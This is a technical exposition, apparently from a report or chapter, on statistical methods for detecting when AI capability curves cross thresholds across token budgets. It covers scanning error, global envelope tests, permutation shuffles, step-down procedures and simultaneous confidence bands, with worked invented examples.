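In an earlier example, Loosmore and Ford built the same kind of envelope from 99 simulated patterns of randomly placed points. Of the 99 simulated curves, 74 formed part of the envelope's edge at one or more distances. The curve for a new random pattern would therefore fall outside the envelope at one or more distances about 74% of the time, although researchers using such envelopes commonly assumed an error rate of 1%. The error rate was twice that of the cell example, which used the same recipe but a different summary of the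 pattern and a different range of distances. Myllymäki and colleagues conclude that fixing the recipe in advance leads to "an unpredictable level of error".

Baddeley, Diggle and colleagues (2014) agree in *On tests of spatial pattern based on simulation envelopes* that ecologists had identified a common mistake in interpreting the envelopes. Myllymäki and colleagues cite their review for the view that pointwise envelopes should serve only as a diagnostic plot.

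### Crossings that come too early

Scanning can also give the wrong budget for a real crossing. In the invented study below, the threshold is 50%, and the model's true score stays just under it up to 16 million tokens, then jumps to 60% at 32 million. The evaluators test the model on 400 freshly drawn tasks at each budget. The last column shows how often the rule would pick each budget if they repeated the study many times.

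| Budget (tokens) | True score | Observed score | Lower bound | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Just under 50% | 49.25% | 45.1% | 5.0% |
| 2 million | Just under 50% | 54.50% | 50.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 million | Just under 50% | 49.00% | 44.9% | 4.5% |
| 8 million | Just under 50% | 50.75% | 46.6% | 4.3% |
| 16 million | Just under 50% | 49.50% | 45.4% | 4.1% |
| 32 million | 60% | 60.50% | 56.5% | 77% |

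In this study, the evaluators would report a first crossing at 2 million tokens, one-sixteenth of the correct budget. Across repeated studies, they would place the crossing too early about 23% of the time. The rule stops at the first budget whose lower bound clears the threshold, so later results can't correct a false crossing. Here, the lower bounds at the next three budgets all fall short of the threshold. The observed score at a false crossing is also too high, because with 400 tasks it has to exceed about 54% before its lower bound clears 50%.

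The typical estimate can still be late. If a curve rises gently through the threshold, the lower bound usually clears the threshold only some way past the true crossing. With 100 tasks, for example, the observed score has to be about eight percentage points above a 50% threshold before the lower bound clears it.

Rousselet found both early and late onset estimates in simulated brain recordings where a signal began at 160 milliseconds. He took the first statistically significant moment as the estimated onset and compared several corrections for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction aims to limit the share of positives that are false, a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false positive. With it, 32.3% of estimates were too early, yet the median estimate was 22 milliseconds late. A stricter correction, based on the largest value anywhere on the curve, reduced the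 share of early estimates to 1.5% but made the median 44 milliseconds late.

Rousselet adds that even a strict correction doesn't test for an onset directly. An onset requires an effect to be absent and then present, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that the effect was absent.

### Consecutive exceedances and smoothing

A common remedy is to declare a crossing only when several neighbouring points clear the threshold. On ten independent points, requiring two in a row cuts the error rate from 40% to about 2%, below the intended 5%. On ten points where every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the rate is about 6%. On 100 independent points, it is about 21%. Evaluators who require two in a row therefore can't know their error rate without knowing the number of points and the correlation between the points' errors.

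In 1991, Donald Guthrie and Jennifer Buchwald proposed a version of this rule for brain recordings in which the required run length depended on both quantities. *Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests* (Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris, 2015) surveyed 58 later studies that used it and found that only 7% reported the correlation and chose a suitable run length. The most common choice was 11 points, regardless of the recording.

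Piai and colleagues then tested the rule on real recordings from 14 people. They randomly split each person's trials into two sets 1,000 times, so any difference between the sets was due to chance. False positives became more common with shorter required runs, longer recordings and heavier filtering, a form of smoothing. They also note that the method doesn't control the chance of placing an onset too early, although 32% of the surveyed studies used it to identify exactly when two signals diverged or converged.

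A different rule requires every larger budget to clear the threshold as well. This is equivalent to testing the budgets in a fixed order, from the largest down.

Smoothing the curve before scanning it leaves fewer separate chances for a false crossing. In the formula above, doubling $W$ from a tenth to a fifth of the curve's length lowers the error rate from about 52% to 32%, still far above 5%. Smoothing also makes chance runs of exceedances longer, which weakens any rule that relies on consecutive exceedances.

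Smoothing can also distort the curve. If the true scores were 40%, 40%, 40%, 70% and 70% at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, averaging each score with its two neighbours would change the 40% at 4 million to 50%. The smoothed curve would then reach a 50% threshold at 4 million tokens instead of 8 million. Running more tasks wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from the averaging rather than from chance.

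Pataky, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothing can systematically bias small samples of one-dimensional biomechanical continua*, measured this distortion in about ten million simulations. They added noise to six known curves, smoothed the results with four families of methods, and tested whether the average differed from the original curve. The false positive rate was about 5% without smoothing but approached 100% in many cases with it, even though the test allowed for the smoothness of the curves. Larger samples raised the rate further because they reduced the random error but not the distortion. Some of the distortions were too small to matter in practice, but on a capability curve even a small one can move a crossing if the curve is nearly flat at the threshold.

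### Where AI evaluations face this problem

How much scanning inflates the error rate depends on how evaluators build the curve. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) takes one set of answers and counts each as wrong at every budget smaller than the number of tokens it used. This cumulative curve can only rise as the budget grows, so scanning it does not inflate the error rate.

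The inflation of the error rate returns when evaluators run the model separately at each budget. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, did this with a small reasoning model on sets of 200 mathematics problems. They forced it to stop reasoning after 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and give an answer. More reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the curve can fall as well as rise. Using the same problems at every budget correlates the errors, which limits the inflation.

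Oladri and colleagues looked for the smallest token budget at which the model reached 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stayed there at all higher budgets. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the estimate was 256 tokens, but its 95% interval ran from 256 to 4,096, the entire range of capped budgets. Accuracy hardly changed with the budget, so small chance differences could move the estimated crossing a long way.

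Scores can also move up and down between training checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, without any lasting change in capability. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured these fluctuations in ten small models that differed only in their random starting values or the order of their training data, and found that some benchmarks were much noisier than others. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same method on the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. It dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models tended to swing between favouring one answer and the other.

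If the errors at 50 checkpoints were independent and the underlying score was just below the threshold, scanning them would produce at least one false crossing about 92% of the time. Sharing test questions across checkpoints would lower that figure. But an interval that accounts only for the choice of questions omits the fluctuations between checkpoints, so even a single test of the underlying trend can have an error rate above the nominal 5%.

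The same problem arises when comparing two models, even if both curves can only rise, because the difference between them can still fall. If one model scores 10%, 20% and 50% at three budgets and the other scores 5%, 30% and 40%, the first model's lead is 5 points, then −10, then 10. When we scan the difference for the first budget at which one model is ahead, a lead could arise by chance at any of several budgets.

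Evaluators often scan curves for several domains or prompts at once. In the movement data, Pataky and colleagues found that the median error rate rose from 38% with one curve to 76% with three independent curves and 94.5% with six. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that results on AI benchmarks are usually somewhat correlated, because different models and prompts face the same test items. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which compares models under different scoring protocols, controls the family-wise error rate with one wider multiplier for all the intervals on a benchmark.

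The count has to include curves that evaluators inspected but left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 pairs because the analysis tested all of them. Similarly, an evaluator who scans curves for ten domains and publishes only the one that crosses the threshold has searched ten curves. A developer who repeats the search for each new model adds more curves to the count.

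## Running a global envelope test on evaluation curves

A global envelope test compares an observed curve with many curves generated under a null hypothesis. The whole comparison counts as one test, however many budgets it covers. The documentation for *GET*, which implements the method, lists uses from astronomy to fisheries but none in AI evaluation. No published evaluation report appears to use the test either, so its application to capability curves has to be worked out from the method itself.

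### From null curves to an envelope

Suppose evaluators have run a new model and its predecessor on the same tasks at ten token budgets. The observed curve is the new model's score minus its predecessor's at each budget, and the evaluators want to know whether the new model is ahead anywhere. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the budgets, the error rate $\alpha$ and the number of null curves $s$ before looking at the results.
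2. Generate $s$ curves under the null hypothesis, either by simulation or by shuffling the real results. Call the observed curve $T_1$ and the null curves $T_2, \dots, T_{s+1}$.
3. At each budget $b$, rank all $s+1$ curves from highest to lowest. The highest gets rank 1. Write $R_i(b)$ for the rank of curve $i$.
4. Find each curve's extreme rank, which is the smallest rank it has at any budget: $R_i = \min_b R_i(b)$.
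5. Compare the observed curve's extreme rank with those of the null curves. The p-value is the share of all $s+1$ curves that are at least as extreme as the observed one.
6. Draw the matching envelope. Its upper edge at each budget is the $k_\alpha$-th highest value there, where

$$k_\alpha = \max\{k : \#\{i : R_i < k\} \le \alpha(s+1)\}.$$

The formula sets the edge as low as possible while leaving no more than a share $\alpha$ of the curves above it at any budget. A two-sided test ranks each curve from both the top and the bottom at every budget and keeps the smaller rank, and its envelope also has a lower edge.

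Myllymäki and colleagues applied a two-sided test to the positions of 123 young trees, using 2,499 simulated curves. The critical rank $k_\alpha$ was 5, so the envelope ran from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest value at each distance. A pointwise 95% envelope from the same curves would have run from roughly the 63rd-lowest to the 63rd-highest value.

Their simulations also suggest that evaluators can safely include every budget of interest. The rank test kept good power as the range of distances grew, whereas the power of tests that summed deviations along the whole curve depended much more on the range.

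### Why the error rate is exact

The guarantee depends on the observed and null curves being exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Only chance then distinguishes the observed curve from the null curves. Independent simulations from the process that produced the data meet this condition, as do some kinds of shuffling.

Myllymäki and colleagues prove the following lemma. Suppose that the $s+1$ curves are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, that some rule orders them from most to least extreme without ties, and that $\alpha(s+1)$ is a whole number. Let

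$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null curves more extreme than } T_1\}}{s+1}.$$

Then a test that rejects when $p \le \alpha$ has a false-positive rate of exactly $\alpha$.

If there are no ties, each of the $s+1$ curves has its own place in the ordering. Because the curves are exchangeable, the observed curve is equally likely to be in any of these places. The probability that it is in one of the first $\alpha(s+1)$ places is therefore $\alpha(s+1)/(s+1) = \alpha$.

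The lemma requires no assumptions about the shape of the curve, the correlation between budgets or the distribution of the scores. It holds for 19 null curves as well as for 2,499. Analysts tend to choose 99, 999 or 2,499 simulations instead of round numbers because $\alpha(s+1)$ must be a whole number.

Simulating more null curves still makes the result more repeatable. Suppose infinitely many null curves would give a p-value of 0.04. With 99 null curves, a 5% test would reject in about 64% of repetitions of the simulation, so two teams analysing the same data could easily disagree. With 2,499 null curves, it would reject in about 99%.

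### Ties and the p-value interval

Extreme ranks don't satisfy the no-ties condition. A different curve can be highest at each budget, and all of these curves then have an extreme rank of 1. Myllymäki and colleagues deal with this by reporting an interval for the p-value, whose ends are

$$p_- = \frac{\#\{i : R_i < R_1\}}{s+1}, \qquad p_+ = \frac{\#\{i : R_i \le R_1\}}{s+1}.$$

The lower end, $p_-$, counts every tied null curve as less extreme than the observed one, and the upper end, $p_+$, counts every tied curve as at least as extreme. If $p_+ \le \alpha$, the evaluators reject the null hypothesis, and the observed curve lies strictly outside the envelope at some budget. If $p_- > \alpha$, they don't reject it, and the curve lies strictly inside the envelope at every budget. If $p_- \le \alpha < p_+$, the curve touches the envelope without leaving it, and the test is inconclusive.

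Consider 19 null curves and one observed curve at four budgets, with large values counting as extreme. The observed curve is highest at three budgets, and one null curve, N, is highest at the fourth.

| Budget (tokens) | Rank of observed curve | Rank of null curve N | Best rank among the other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 million | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 million | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 million | 2 | 1 | 3 |
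| Extreme rank | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No curve has an extreme rank below 1, so $p_- = 0/20 = 0$. Two curves have an extreme rank of 1, so $p_+ = 2/20 = 0.10$. Because 0.05 lies between these values, a 5% test is undecided, even though the observed curve was highest at three of the four budgets. With so few null curves, the plain rank test could reject only if the observed curve were highest at all four.

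The extreme rank length refinement breaks such ties by counting how often each curve has its extreme rank, then how often it has the next rank if the counts are equal, and so on. Evaluators can do this by sorting each curve's ranks from smallest to largest and comparing the lists from the left. The observed curve has (1, 1, 1, 2) and N has (1, 2, 3, 5). The observed curve has the smaller number in second place, so it is more extreme than N and the most extreme of all 20 curves. Its p-value is $1/20 = 0.05$, and the 5% test rejects.

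The refined p-value always lies above $p_-$ and at or below $p_+$. It also has a different envelope. To draw it, the evaluators set aside the most extreme 5% of curves, here only the observed one, and place the edge at the highest of the remaining 19 curves at each budget. The observed curve is above this edge at the first three budgets and below it at 8 million tokens.

For the plain rank test, Myllymäki and colleagues recommend at least 2,500 simulations at the 5% level. In their experiments with random point patterns, the p-value interval was then about 0.01 wide near 0.05, which left few results undecided.

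Their curves had many more points than most capability curves. In a one-sided test without tied scores, only one curve can hold a given rank at each budget, so the interval can't be wider than the number of budgets divided by $s+1$. With ten budgets, 999 null curves keep the width to 0.01 or less. The argument is weaker for coarse scores because they often tie exactly.

### Envelopes from few simulations

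If generating null curves is slow, evaluators can fix the shape of the envelope in advance and use the simulations only to set its size. The studentised envelope has edges at

$$T_0(b) \pm u\,\mathrm{sd}(b),$$

where $T_0(b)$ is the average curve under the null hypothesis and $\mathrm{sd}(b)$ is the standard deviation of the null curves at budget $b$. For each of the $s+1$ curves, the evaluators find the largest distance from $T_0$ at any budget, measured in standard deviations. The multiplier $u$ is the $\alpha(s+1)$-th largest of these distances. With 99 null curves and a 5% error rate, it is the fifth largest.

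This envelope is symmetric, which is a poor fit when the null score is close to 0%, because chance can then raise the observed score much further than it can lower it. The directional quantile envelope therefore uses two scales, the distances from $T_0$ to the upper and lower 2.5% points of the null curves. Neither envelope works at a budget where every null curve has the same score, because both would divide by zero.

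The scaling matters because the size of chance errors changes along a capability curve. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points at a score of 5% and 5 points at 50%. An envelope of constant width would be too wide to detect a modest difference at small budgets.

Myllymäki and colleagues re-examined the cell-membrane particles for which a pointwise envelope had an error rate of about 36%. A constant-width global envelope didn't reject the null hypothesis, but the studentised, directional quantile and rank envelopes all did. The studentised and directional quantile envelopes needed only 99 simulations and gave the same result with 2,499. The data departed from the null hypothesis at very short distances and at around 15 pixels. The pointwise plot had also suggested that particles attract each other at larger distances, but the global tests did not confirm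 this.

Several other measures order the curves by their ranks but break ties differently. The continuous rank measures how far a curve stands out from its neighbours. If the highest curve at some budget is $g$ points above the second-highest, and the second-highest is $w$ points above the lowest, the highest curve's continuous rank there is $e^{-g/w}$. With $w = 20$, a gap of 4 points gives 0.82 and a gap of 20 points gives 0.37, which is more extreme.

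| Measure | What makes a curve extreme | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rank | Its most extreme rank at any budget | Thousands of null curves |
| Extreme rank length | The same rank, then how many budgets share it | A modest lead across many budgets |
| Continuous rank | How far it stands out at its most extreme budget | A large lead at a few budgets |
| Area | Its extreme rank, then how far and how widely it stands out | No firm expectation |
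| Studentised | Largest distance from the average, in standard deviations | Few null curves, symmetric errors |
| Directional quantile | Largest distance from the average, scaled separately above and below | Few null curves, skewed errors |

*Comparison of non-parametric global envelopes* (Myllymäki and Mrkvička, 2020) tested all of these except the studentised measure on sets of 20 to 10,240 simulated curves. One curve in each set was altered, either along its whole length or only in the first tenth, and the study recorded how often each measure detected it. Extreme rank length was best at detecting the long, shallow departure. The continuous rank and directional quantile measures were typically best at detecting the short one, and the area measure did reasonably well at both.

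All the measures gave equivalent results with enough curves, and fewer curves were needed when they were strongly correlated. When no curve was altered, the observed false positive rates of a nominal 5% test were between 3.5% and 6.7% for every measure except the plain extreme rank, whose rates ranged from 0% to 5.1%.

Evaluators have to choose the measure before they see the curve, since trying all six would be another form of scanning.

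The test also extends to several benchmarks. *GET* can join curves with the same number of budgets end to end into one long curve. For curves of different lengths, it first computes a measure for each benchmark and then applies extreme rank length to those measures, which gives every benchmark the same weight. In both cases, $\alpha$ applies to all the benchmarks jointly.

### Shuffling results between two models

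The easiest null hypothesis to simulate is that two models perform identically. Mrkvička, Myllymäki and colleagues (2016), in *A One-way ANOVA Test for Functional Data with Graphical Interpretation*, test the same kind of hypothesis for groups of curves, such as the spending records of 29 European countries in three groups. They shuffle whole curves between groups and show that the results are exchangeable if all the curves come from the same random process.

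An AI evaluation needs a slightly different shuffle, done within each task, because both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose each model has five trajectories per task. For every task, the evaluators pool the ten trajectories and randomly assign five to each model. They then recompute the difference between the two curves. Repeating this procedure $s$ times produces the null curves. If the two models' trajectories have the same distribution on every task, the real assignment is as likely as any other, so the lemma applies.

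The evaluators have to shuffle each trajectory as a unit, keeping its results at all budgets together. The null curves then have the same kind of correlation between budgets as the observed curve, and the evaluators don't have to estimate it. They also have to shuffle only within each task. If they mixed trajectories from different tasks, one model could receive most of the runs on the hardest problems, which can't happen in the real study. The null curves would usually vary too much, and the test would miss real differences.

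A shuffle can work even for a single task, though the result would apply only to that task. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, is one task with five trajectories per model. There are 252 ways to assign ten trajectories to two models, five to each, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004.

Rejecting this null hypothesis shows that the models differ, but not that either has reached a threshold. If the new model's score rises from 10% to 20% while its predecessor's stays near 5%, the test may reject decisively although both are far below a threshold of 50%. If both score 60%, the test will usually not reject, although both are above the threshold. Evaluators can use the test directly to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold only when a policy defines that threshold by comparison with an earlier model.

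The null hypothesis also requires more than equal average scores. Two models could have the same average at every budget but differ in how consistently they solve each task, and their curves would then not be exactly exchangeable under the shuffle. Mrkvička and colleagues offer a correction for groups with unequal variances, but its guarantee holds only for large samples and normally distributed curves.

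### Simulating a model at the threshold

To test whether a model has reached $c$ at some budget, evaluators need null curves from a model that has not. The null hypothesis includes every curve that stays below $c$, so they must choose which one to simulate. One cautious choice is a true score of exactly $c$ at every budget, which is the limit of the curves that stay below $c$.

The invented study above had 100 random tasks at each of five budgets and a threshold of 50%. If the evaluators drew new tasks for each budget, they can simulate a null curve by tossing a fair coin 100 times per budget and recording the share of heads. The highest of the five scores reaches 62% in about 5.1% of simulated studies and 63% in about 3.0%, so a test at the 5% level rejects if any score is 63% or higher. The model scored 61% at 8 million tokens, which is inside the envelope, and 66% at 16 million, which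 is outside. A model with a true success rate of 50% at every budget would score 66% or higher on at least one of them in about 0.4% of studies.

As with scanning, the error rate is even lower if the true curve is well below 50% or the errors are positively correlated. This conservatism reduces the test's power, particularly for curves that approach the threshold only at the largest budgets.

Under the same null hypothesis, a cumulative elicitation curve has a true score of $c$ at both the smallest and largest budgets. Such a curve can't fall, so no trajectory succeeds between those budgets, and every simulated curve is a horizontal line. The envelope test then reduces to a single test at the largest budget.

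Evaluators could gain power by simulating a more realistic curve, but then the result depends on that curve. Suppose they assume a true score of 30% at 1 million tokens, but it is really 45%. With 100 tasks and five budgets, the upper edge of the envelope at 1 million tokens would be near 41%. The model's measured score would often be above that edge even though its true score is below the 50% threshold, and the evaluators would report a crossing that hadn't happened.

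### Fitted null curves and the correction

The evaluators might instead fit a curve to the results, for example the best-fitting rising curve that never exceeds 50%, and simulate null curves from it. A null hypothesis is composite when it leaves some quantities unknown, here the height and steepness of the curve. A test that estimates these from the data and then treats them as known is a plug-in test. The lemma no longer guarantees the test's error rate, because the null curves are simulated from a fit to the observed curve alone.

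Plug-in tests are often conservative, meaning that they reject a true null hypothesis too rarely. Fitting pulls the null curves towards the observed one, so the observed curve looks more typical than it should. Myllymäki and colleagues repeatedly simulated a clustered point pattern, fitted the correct type of model to it and ran a rank test at the 5% level. The test rejected in 0.7% of 1,000 repetitions when the curve it examined was closely related to the one used for fitting, and in 4.8% when the two were more loosely related.

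The tests can also reject too often. With a different type of pattern and a poor fitting method, the rank test rejected a true null hypothesis in 6.6% of repetitions, and a constant-width test did so in 9.2%. Evaluators who fit and test the same capability curve are closest to the conservative case, but they can't assume their test is conservative.

*GET* corrects the error rate with a two-stage procedure, which Dao and Genton introduced and Baddeley and others later refined:

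1. Fit the null model to the observed data, simulate a set of null curves from it and compute the ordinary plug-in p-value, $p_1$.
2. Simulate many new datasets from the same fitted model.
3. Treat each new dataset as if it were the real one. Refit the model to it, simulate a fresh set of null curves and compute its plug-in p-value.
4. Report as the adjusted p-value the share of all these p-values, including $p_1$, that are no larger than $p_1$.

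The new datasets show how plug-in p-values are distributed when the null hypothesis is true. If only 5% of them fall below 0.25, then a plug-in p-value of 0.25 corresponds to 0.05 in an exact test. The evaluators draw the adjusted envelope by replacing $\alpha$ with the value below which 5% of the p-values fall.

For the 123 young trees, the adjustment raised the critical rank from 5 to 30, which made the envelope considerably narrower. The observed curve still lay inside the envelope, but a second test, using a different summary of the tree positions, rejected the same model.

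The procedure requires roughly the square of the original number of simulations. With 999 datasets and 999 null curves for each, the evaluators need about a million simulated studies, which can be impractical for complicated spatial models. Simulating benchmark scores takes much less computation, since the computer only draws random successes and failures and never runs the AI model.

The correction doesn't help if the fitted family has the wrong shape. Suppose the true curve jumps from 10% to 45% between two budgets, but the evaluators fit a curve that rises gradually. The observed curve may leave the envelope just after the jump, even though it is below the threshold everywhere. The test would correctly reject the fitted family, but that wouldn't mean the curve had crossed the threshold.

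### Where the curve leaves the envelope

The kind of error control a test provides determines whether the first budget outside the envelope can be read as the place where a difference began. Mrkvička, Kuronen and Myllymäki (2026) distinguish weak from strong control in *A Formal Graphical Inference Framework for Combining Effect Size with Statistical Significance*. Weak control limits the family-wise error rate when the null hypothesis is true at every budget. Strong control limits it regardless of which budgets have a true null hypothesis.

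A single-step test, which builds only one envelope, in general guarantees only weak control. Its overall p-value indicates whether the null hypothesis fails at some budget, but if it does, the test no longer guarantees control of false positives at the other budgets.

Suppose a new model is far ahead of its predecessor at 4 million tokens and exactly level with it at 1, 2 and 8 million, and that errors are independent across budgets. The evaluators generate 19 null curves by shuffling and use the continuous rank measure at the 5% level. The lead at 4 million always makes the observed curve the most extreme of the 20, so they exclude it and draw the envelope through the highest null value at each budget. At each of the three budgets where the models are level, the observed curve has a one-in-20 chance of being above the envelope. The chance of at least one false exceedance is therefore $1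 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. It would be 5% if the models were level at all four budgets.

A false exceedance at 1 or 2 million tokens would make the lead seem to begin earlier than it does, but the evaluators would still be right that the models differ.

Mrkvička and colleagues show that the problem affects the single-step envelopes for extreme rank length, continuous rank and area. These methods use results from all budgets together to determine which curves to set aside, so a large departure at one budget can change the envelope at another. The plain rank and directional quantile envelopes have strong control under subset pivotality, which requires that the joint distribution of results at the budgets with a true null hypothesis be unaffected by what happens at the others.

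The condition is plausible if evaluators run the models separately at each token budget and simulate a fixed null score. It fails if they fit one null curve to all the budgets, because a high score at 8 million tokens then raises the fitted curve at 4 million.

Neuroscientists face the same limitation with cluster-based permutation tests. These tests group neighbouring time points where a signal exceeds a cut-off and compare the largest group with those found in shuffled data. Sassenhagen and Draschkow warned in 2019 that a significant result doesn't establish when or where the effect occurs. The shuffled data simulate the null hypothesis of no effect at any time, so rejecting it supports only the claim that an effect occurs at some time.

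To obtain strong control, Mrkvička and colleagues propose a step-down test:

1. Run the global envelope test on all budgets.
2. If it rejects, declare a difference at the most significant budget and remove that budget.
3. Run the test again on the remaining budgets.
4. Continue until a test doesn't reject.

In the four-budget example, the first test removes the 4-million-token budget. The second test covers only the three budgets without a difference, so the chance of a false declaration returns to 5%. Exact strong control has been proved for the plain rank, continuous rank and directional quantile measures when the curves are exchangeable. For extreme rank length and area, it holds only as the number of shuffles becomes large.

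They checked this on simulated groups of curves with 200 points each. In one set-up, the groups differed only in the first fifth of the curve. With too few shuffles, the step-down tests based on extreme rank length and area exceeded the 5% error rate, but they approached it as the number of shuffles rose towards 4,999. The plain rank version was very conservative. They recommend the continuous rank version, which controlled the error rate and had the most consistent power.

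The step-down continuous rank envelope also did well on real data. In an analysis of population growth in 112 countries, it found 22 significant results, while a common method that applies one cut-off to every point found one. Chance variation differed about fourfold across the data, so a cut-off high enough for the noisiest points hid differences elsewhere.

*GET* also offers envelopes that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the points declared significant. They suit researchers who want to map where an effect occurs and can tolerate a few mistakes. In one example, the package searches 36 years of daily water temperatures from a Czech reservoir for days of the year that have become warmer.

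However, a single wrongly marked budget can make the reported first crossing wrong. If the envelope marks 20 budgets and only the smallest is a mistake, just 5% of the marked budgets are false, but the smallest is the one reported as the first crossing.

Even strong control gives only an upper bound on the budget at which a difference begins. If the smallest budget at which the step-down test declares a difference is 4 million tokens, an undetected difference may still have begun at 1 million. Ruling that out requires upper bounds on the size of the difference at smaller budgets, which a confidence band around the observed curve can provide.

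## Building a simultaneous band and reading the crossing off it

A simultaneous band bounds the true curve above and below at every budget, so it can show both where the curve is still under a threshold and where it has reached that threshold.

### The sup-t band

A pointwise 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed curve. The sup-t band has the same form but a larger multiplier, $q$:

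$$\hat\theta(b) \pm q\,\mathrm{se}(b)$$

Here $\hat\theta(b)$ is the observed score at budget $b$ and $\mathrm{se}(b)$ is its standard error. The band misses the true curve somewhere if the largest standardized error along the curve is greater than $q$:

$$\max_b \frac{|\hat\theta(b)-\theta(b)|}{\mathrm{se}(b)} > q$$

The right value of $q$ is therefore the one that this maximum exceeds in 5% of studies. Evaluators can't compute the maximum for their own study, because they don't know the true curve, but they can estimate how it varies with a multiplier bootstrap. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses this method to compare two models' curves, and Yu, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025), in *SCoRES*, provide a version of it in the programming language R. For a capability curve, it has five steps:

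1. For each task, compute its contribution to the curve at every budget, such as the share of its five trajectories that had succeeded by then. The average contribution over the $n$ tasks is the curve, and the standard deviation of the contributions divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error.
2. Subtract the curve from each task's contributions to get the task's deviations.
3. Draw one random number per task, from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply all of that task's deviations by it.
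4. Average the results at each budget, divide by the standard error there, and record the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The multiplier $q$ is the value that 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

The table below works through one repetition for an invented study with only four tasks, far too few for a real band. The random numbers are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the default in Yu and colleagues' software. Yang draws them from a normal distribution.

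| | 1 million tokens | 4 million tokens | 16 million tokens | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation, task A | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Deviation, task B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Deviation, task C | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Deviation, task D | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +1 |
| Average after multiplying | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | |
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | |
| Standardized error | −1.41 | −1.10 | −0.55 | |

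This repetition records a maximum of 1.41.

Each task keeps the same random number at every budget because the errors in a real study are correlated across budgets. If the benchmark happens to include an unusually easy task, that task raises the curve at many budgets together. Sharing the number reproduces this correlation without estimating it separately. Drawing a new number at each budget would make the simulated errors independent, and the band would usually be too wide.

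The method's guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of tasks grows. Yang checked it by simulating benchmarks of about 1,000 problems that resembled real results. The nominal 95% band contained the whole true curve in 94.4% to 95.2% of the simulations.

The method also needs scores to vary across tasks at every budget. If a model solves none of 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens, the standard error is zero and the band shrinks to a single point, as if the true score were certainly zero. An exact one-sided 95% bound for that single budget would allow a true score of up to about 3%. Evaluators can leave such budgets out of the sup-t band or give them an exact bound with its own share of the error rate.

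### Wider than pointwise, narrower than Bonferroni

The largest error along a curve is at least as large as the error at any one budget, so the sup-t multiplier can't be smaller than the pointwise 1.96. It also can't be larger than the Bonferroni multiplier, which gives the interval at each of $m$ budgets an error rate of 5%/$m$ and so keeps the chance of any miss at or below 5% however the errors are correlated. The sup-t multiplier is the smallest that achieves 5% for the correlation in the data.

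If the errors were identical at every budget, the sup-t multiplier would be 1.96. If they were independent at ten budgets, it would be 2.80, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.81. The multiplier for a capability curve usually lies between these values. In one comparison of curves running from 1 to 128 attempts, Yang computed the multiplier both for all 128 points and for ten of them.

| Points in the band | Pointwise | Sup-t | Bonferroni |
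|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 2.81 |
| 128 | 1.96 | 2.55 | 3.55 |

The true sup-t multiplier can't fall when points are added, so the small drop is bootstrap noise. Filling in the curve barely changed the sup-t band's width, but it made the Bonferroni band about a quarter wider. Evaluators who use a sup-t band therefore have little reason to leave out budgets between those they already report.

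The extra width of a Bonferroni band makes real effects harder to detect. Yang simulated a test of whether one model falls behind another at any number of attempts, using 1,000 problems and a nominal error rate of 5%. With a Bonferroni correction, the false-positive rate was 1.5%, and the test detected a small real loss 11% of the time. The bootstrap version had a false-positive rate of 5.2% and detected the loss about 22% of the time.

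### A band for cumulative success curves

A simultaneous band for a cumulative success curve can be computed without simulation. The curve's height at a given budget is the share of trajectories that first succeeded within that budget. The curve is therefore the empirical distribution function of the number of tokens or attempts needed for a first success, which is infinite for trajectories that never succeed.

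Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a bound on the largest error of such an estimate in 1956, and Pascal Massart established its best constant in 1990. For $n$ independent trajectories,

$$P\left(\max_b |\hat\theta(b)-\theta(b)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the error rate $\delta$ gives the half-width of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) band:

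$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 trajectories and a 5% error rate, the band has a half-width of 0.136. At a score of 50%, a pointwise interval has a half-width of 0.098, so covering every budget makes the interval about 39% wider there. The guarantee holds for any number of trajectories and budgets, regardless of what happens within a trajectory, so a model may learn from its earlier attempts. Narrowing the half-width to 0.05 takes 738 trajectories.

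The DKW band has the same width everywhere, which makes it inefficient for low scores. At a score of 5%, a pointwise interval from 100 trajectories has a half-width of only 0.043, less than a third of the DKW band's. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for their onset point at 5%. To show with the DKW band that the true curve had reached 5%, evaluators would need an observed score of at least 18.6%. A sup-t band narrows where the standard error is small, so it suits low thresholds better, provided enough tasks have been solved for the bootstrap to work.

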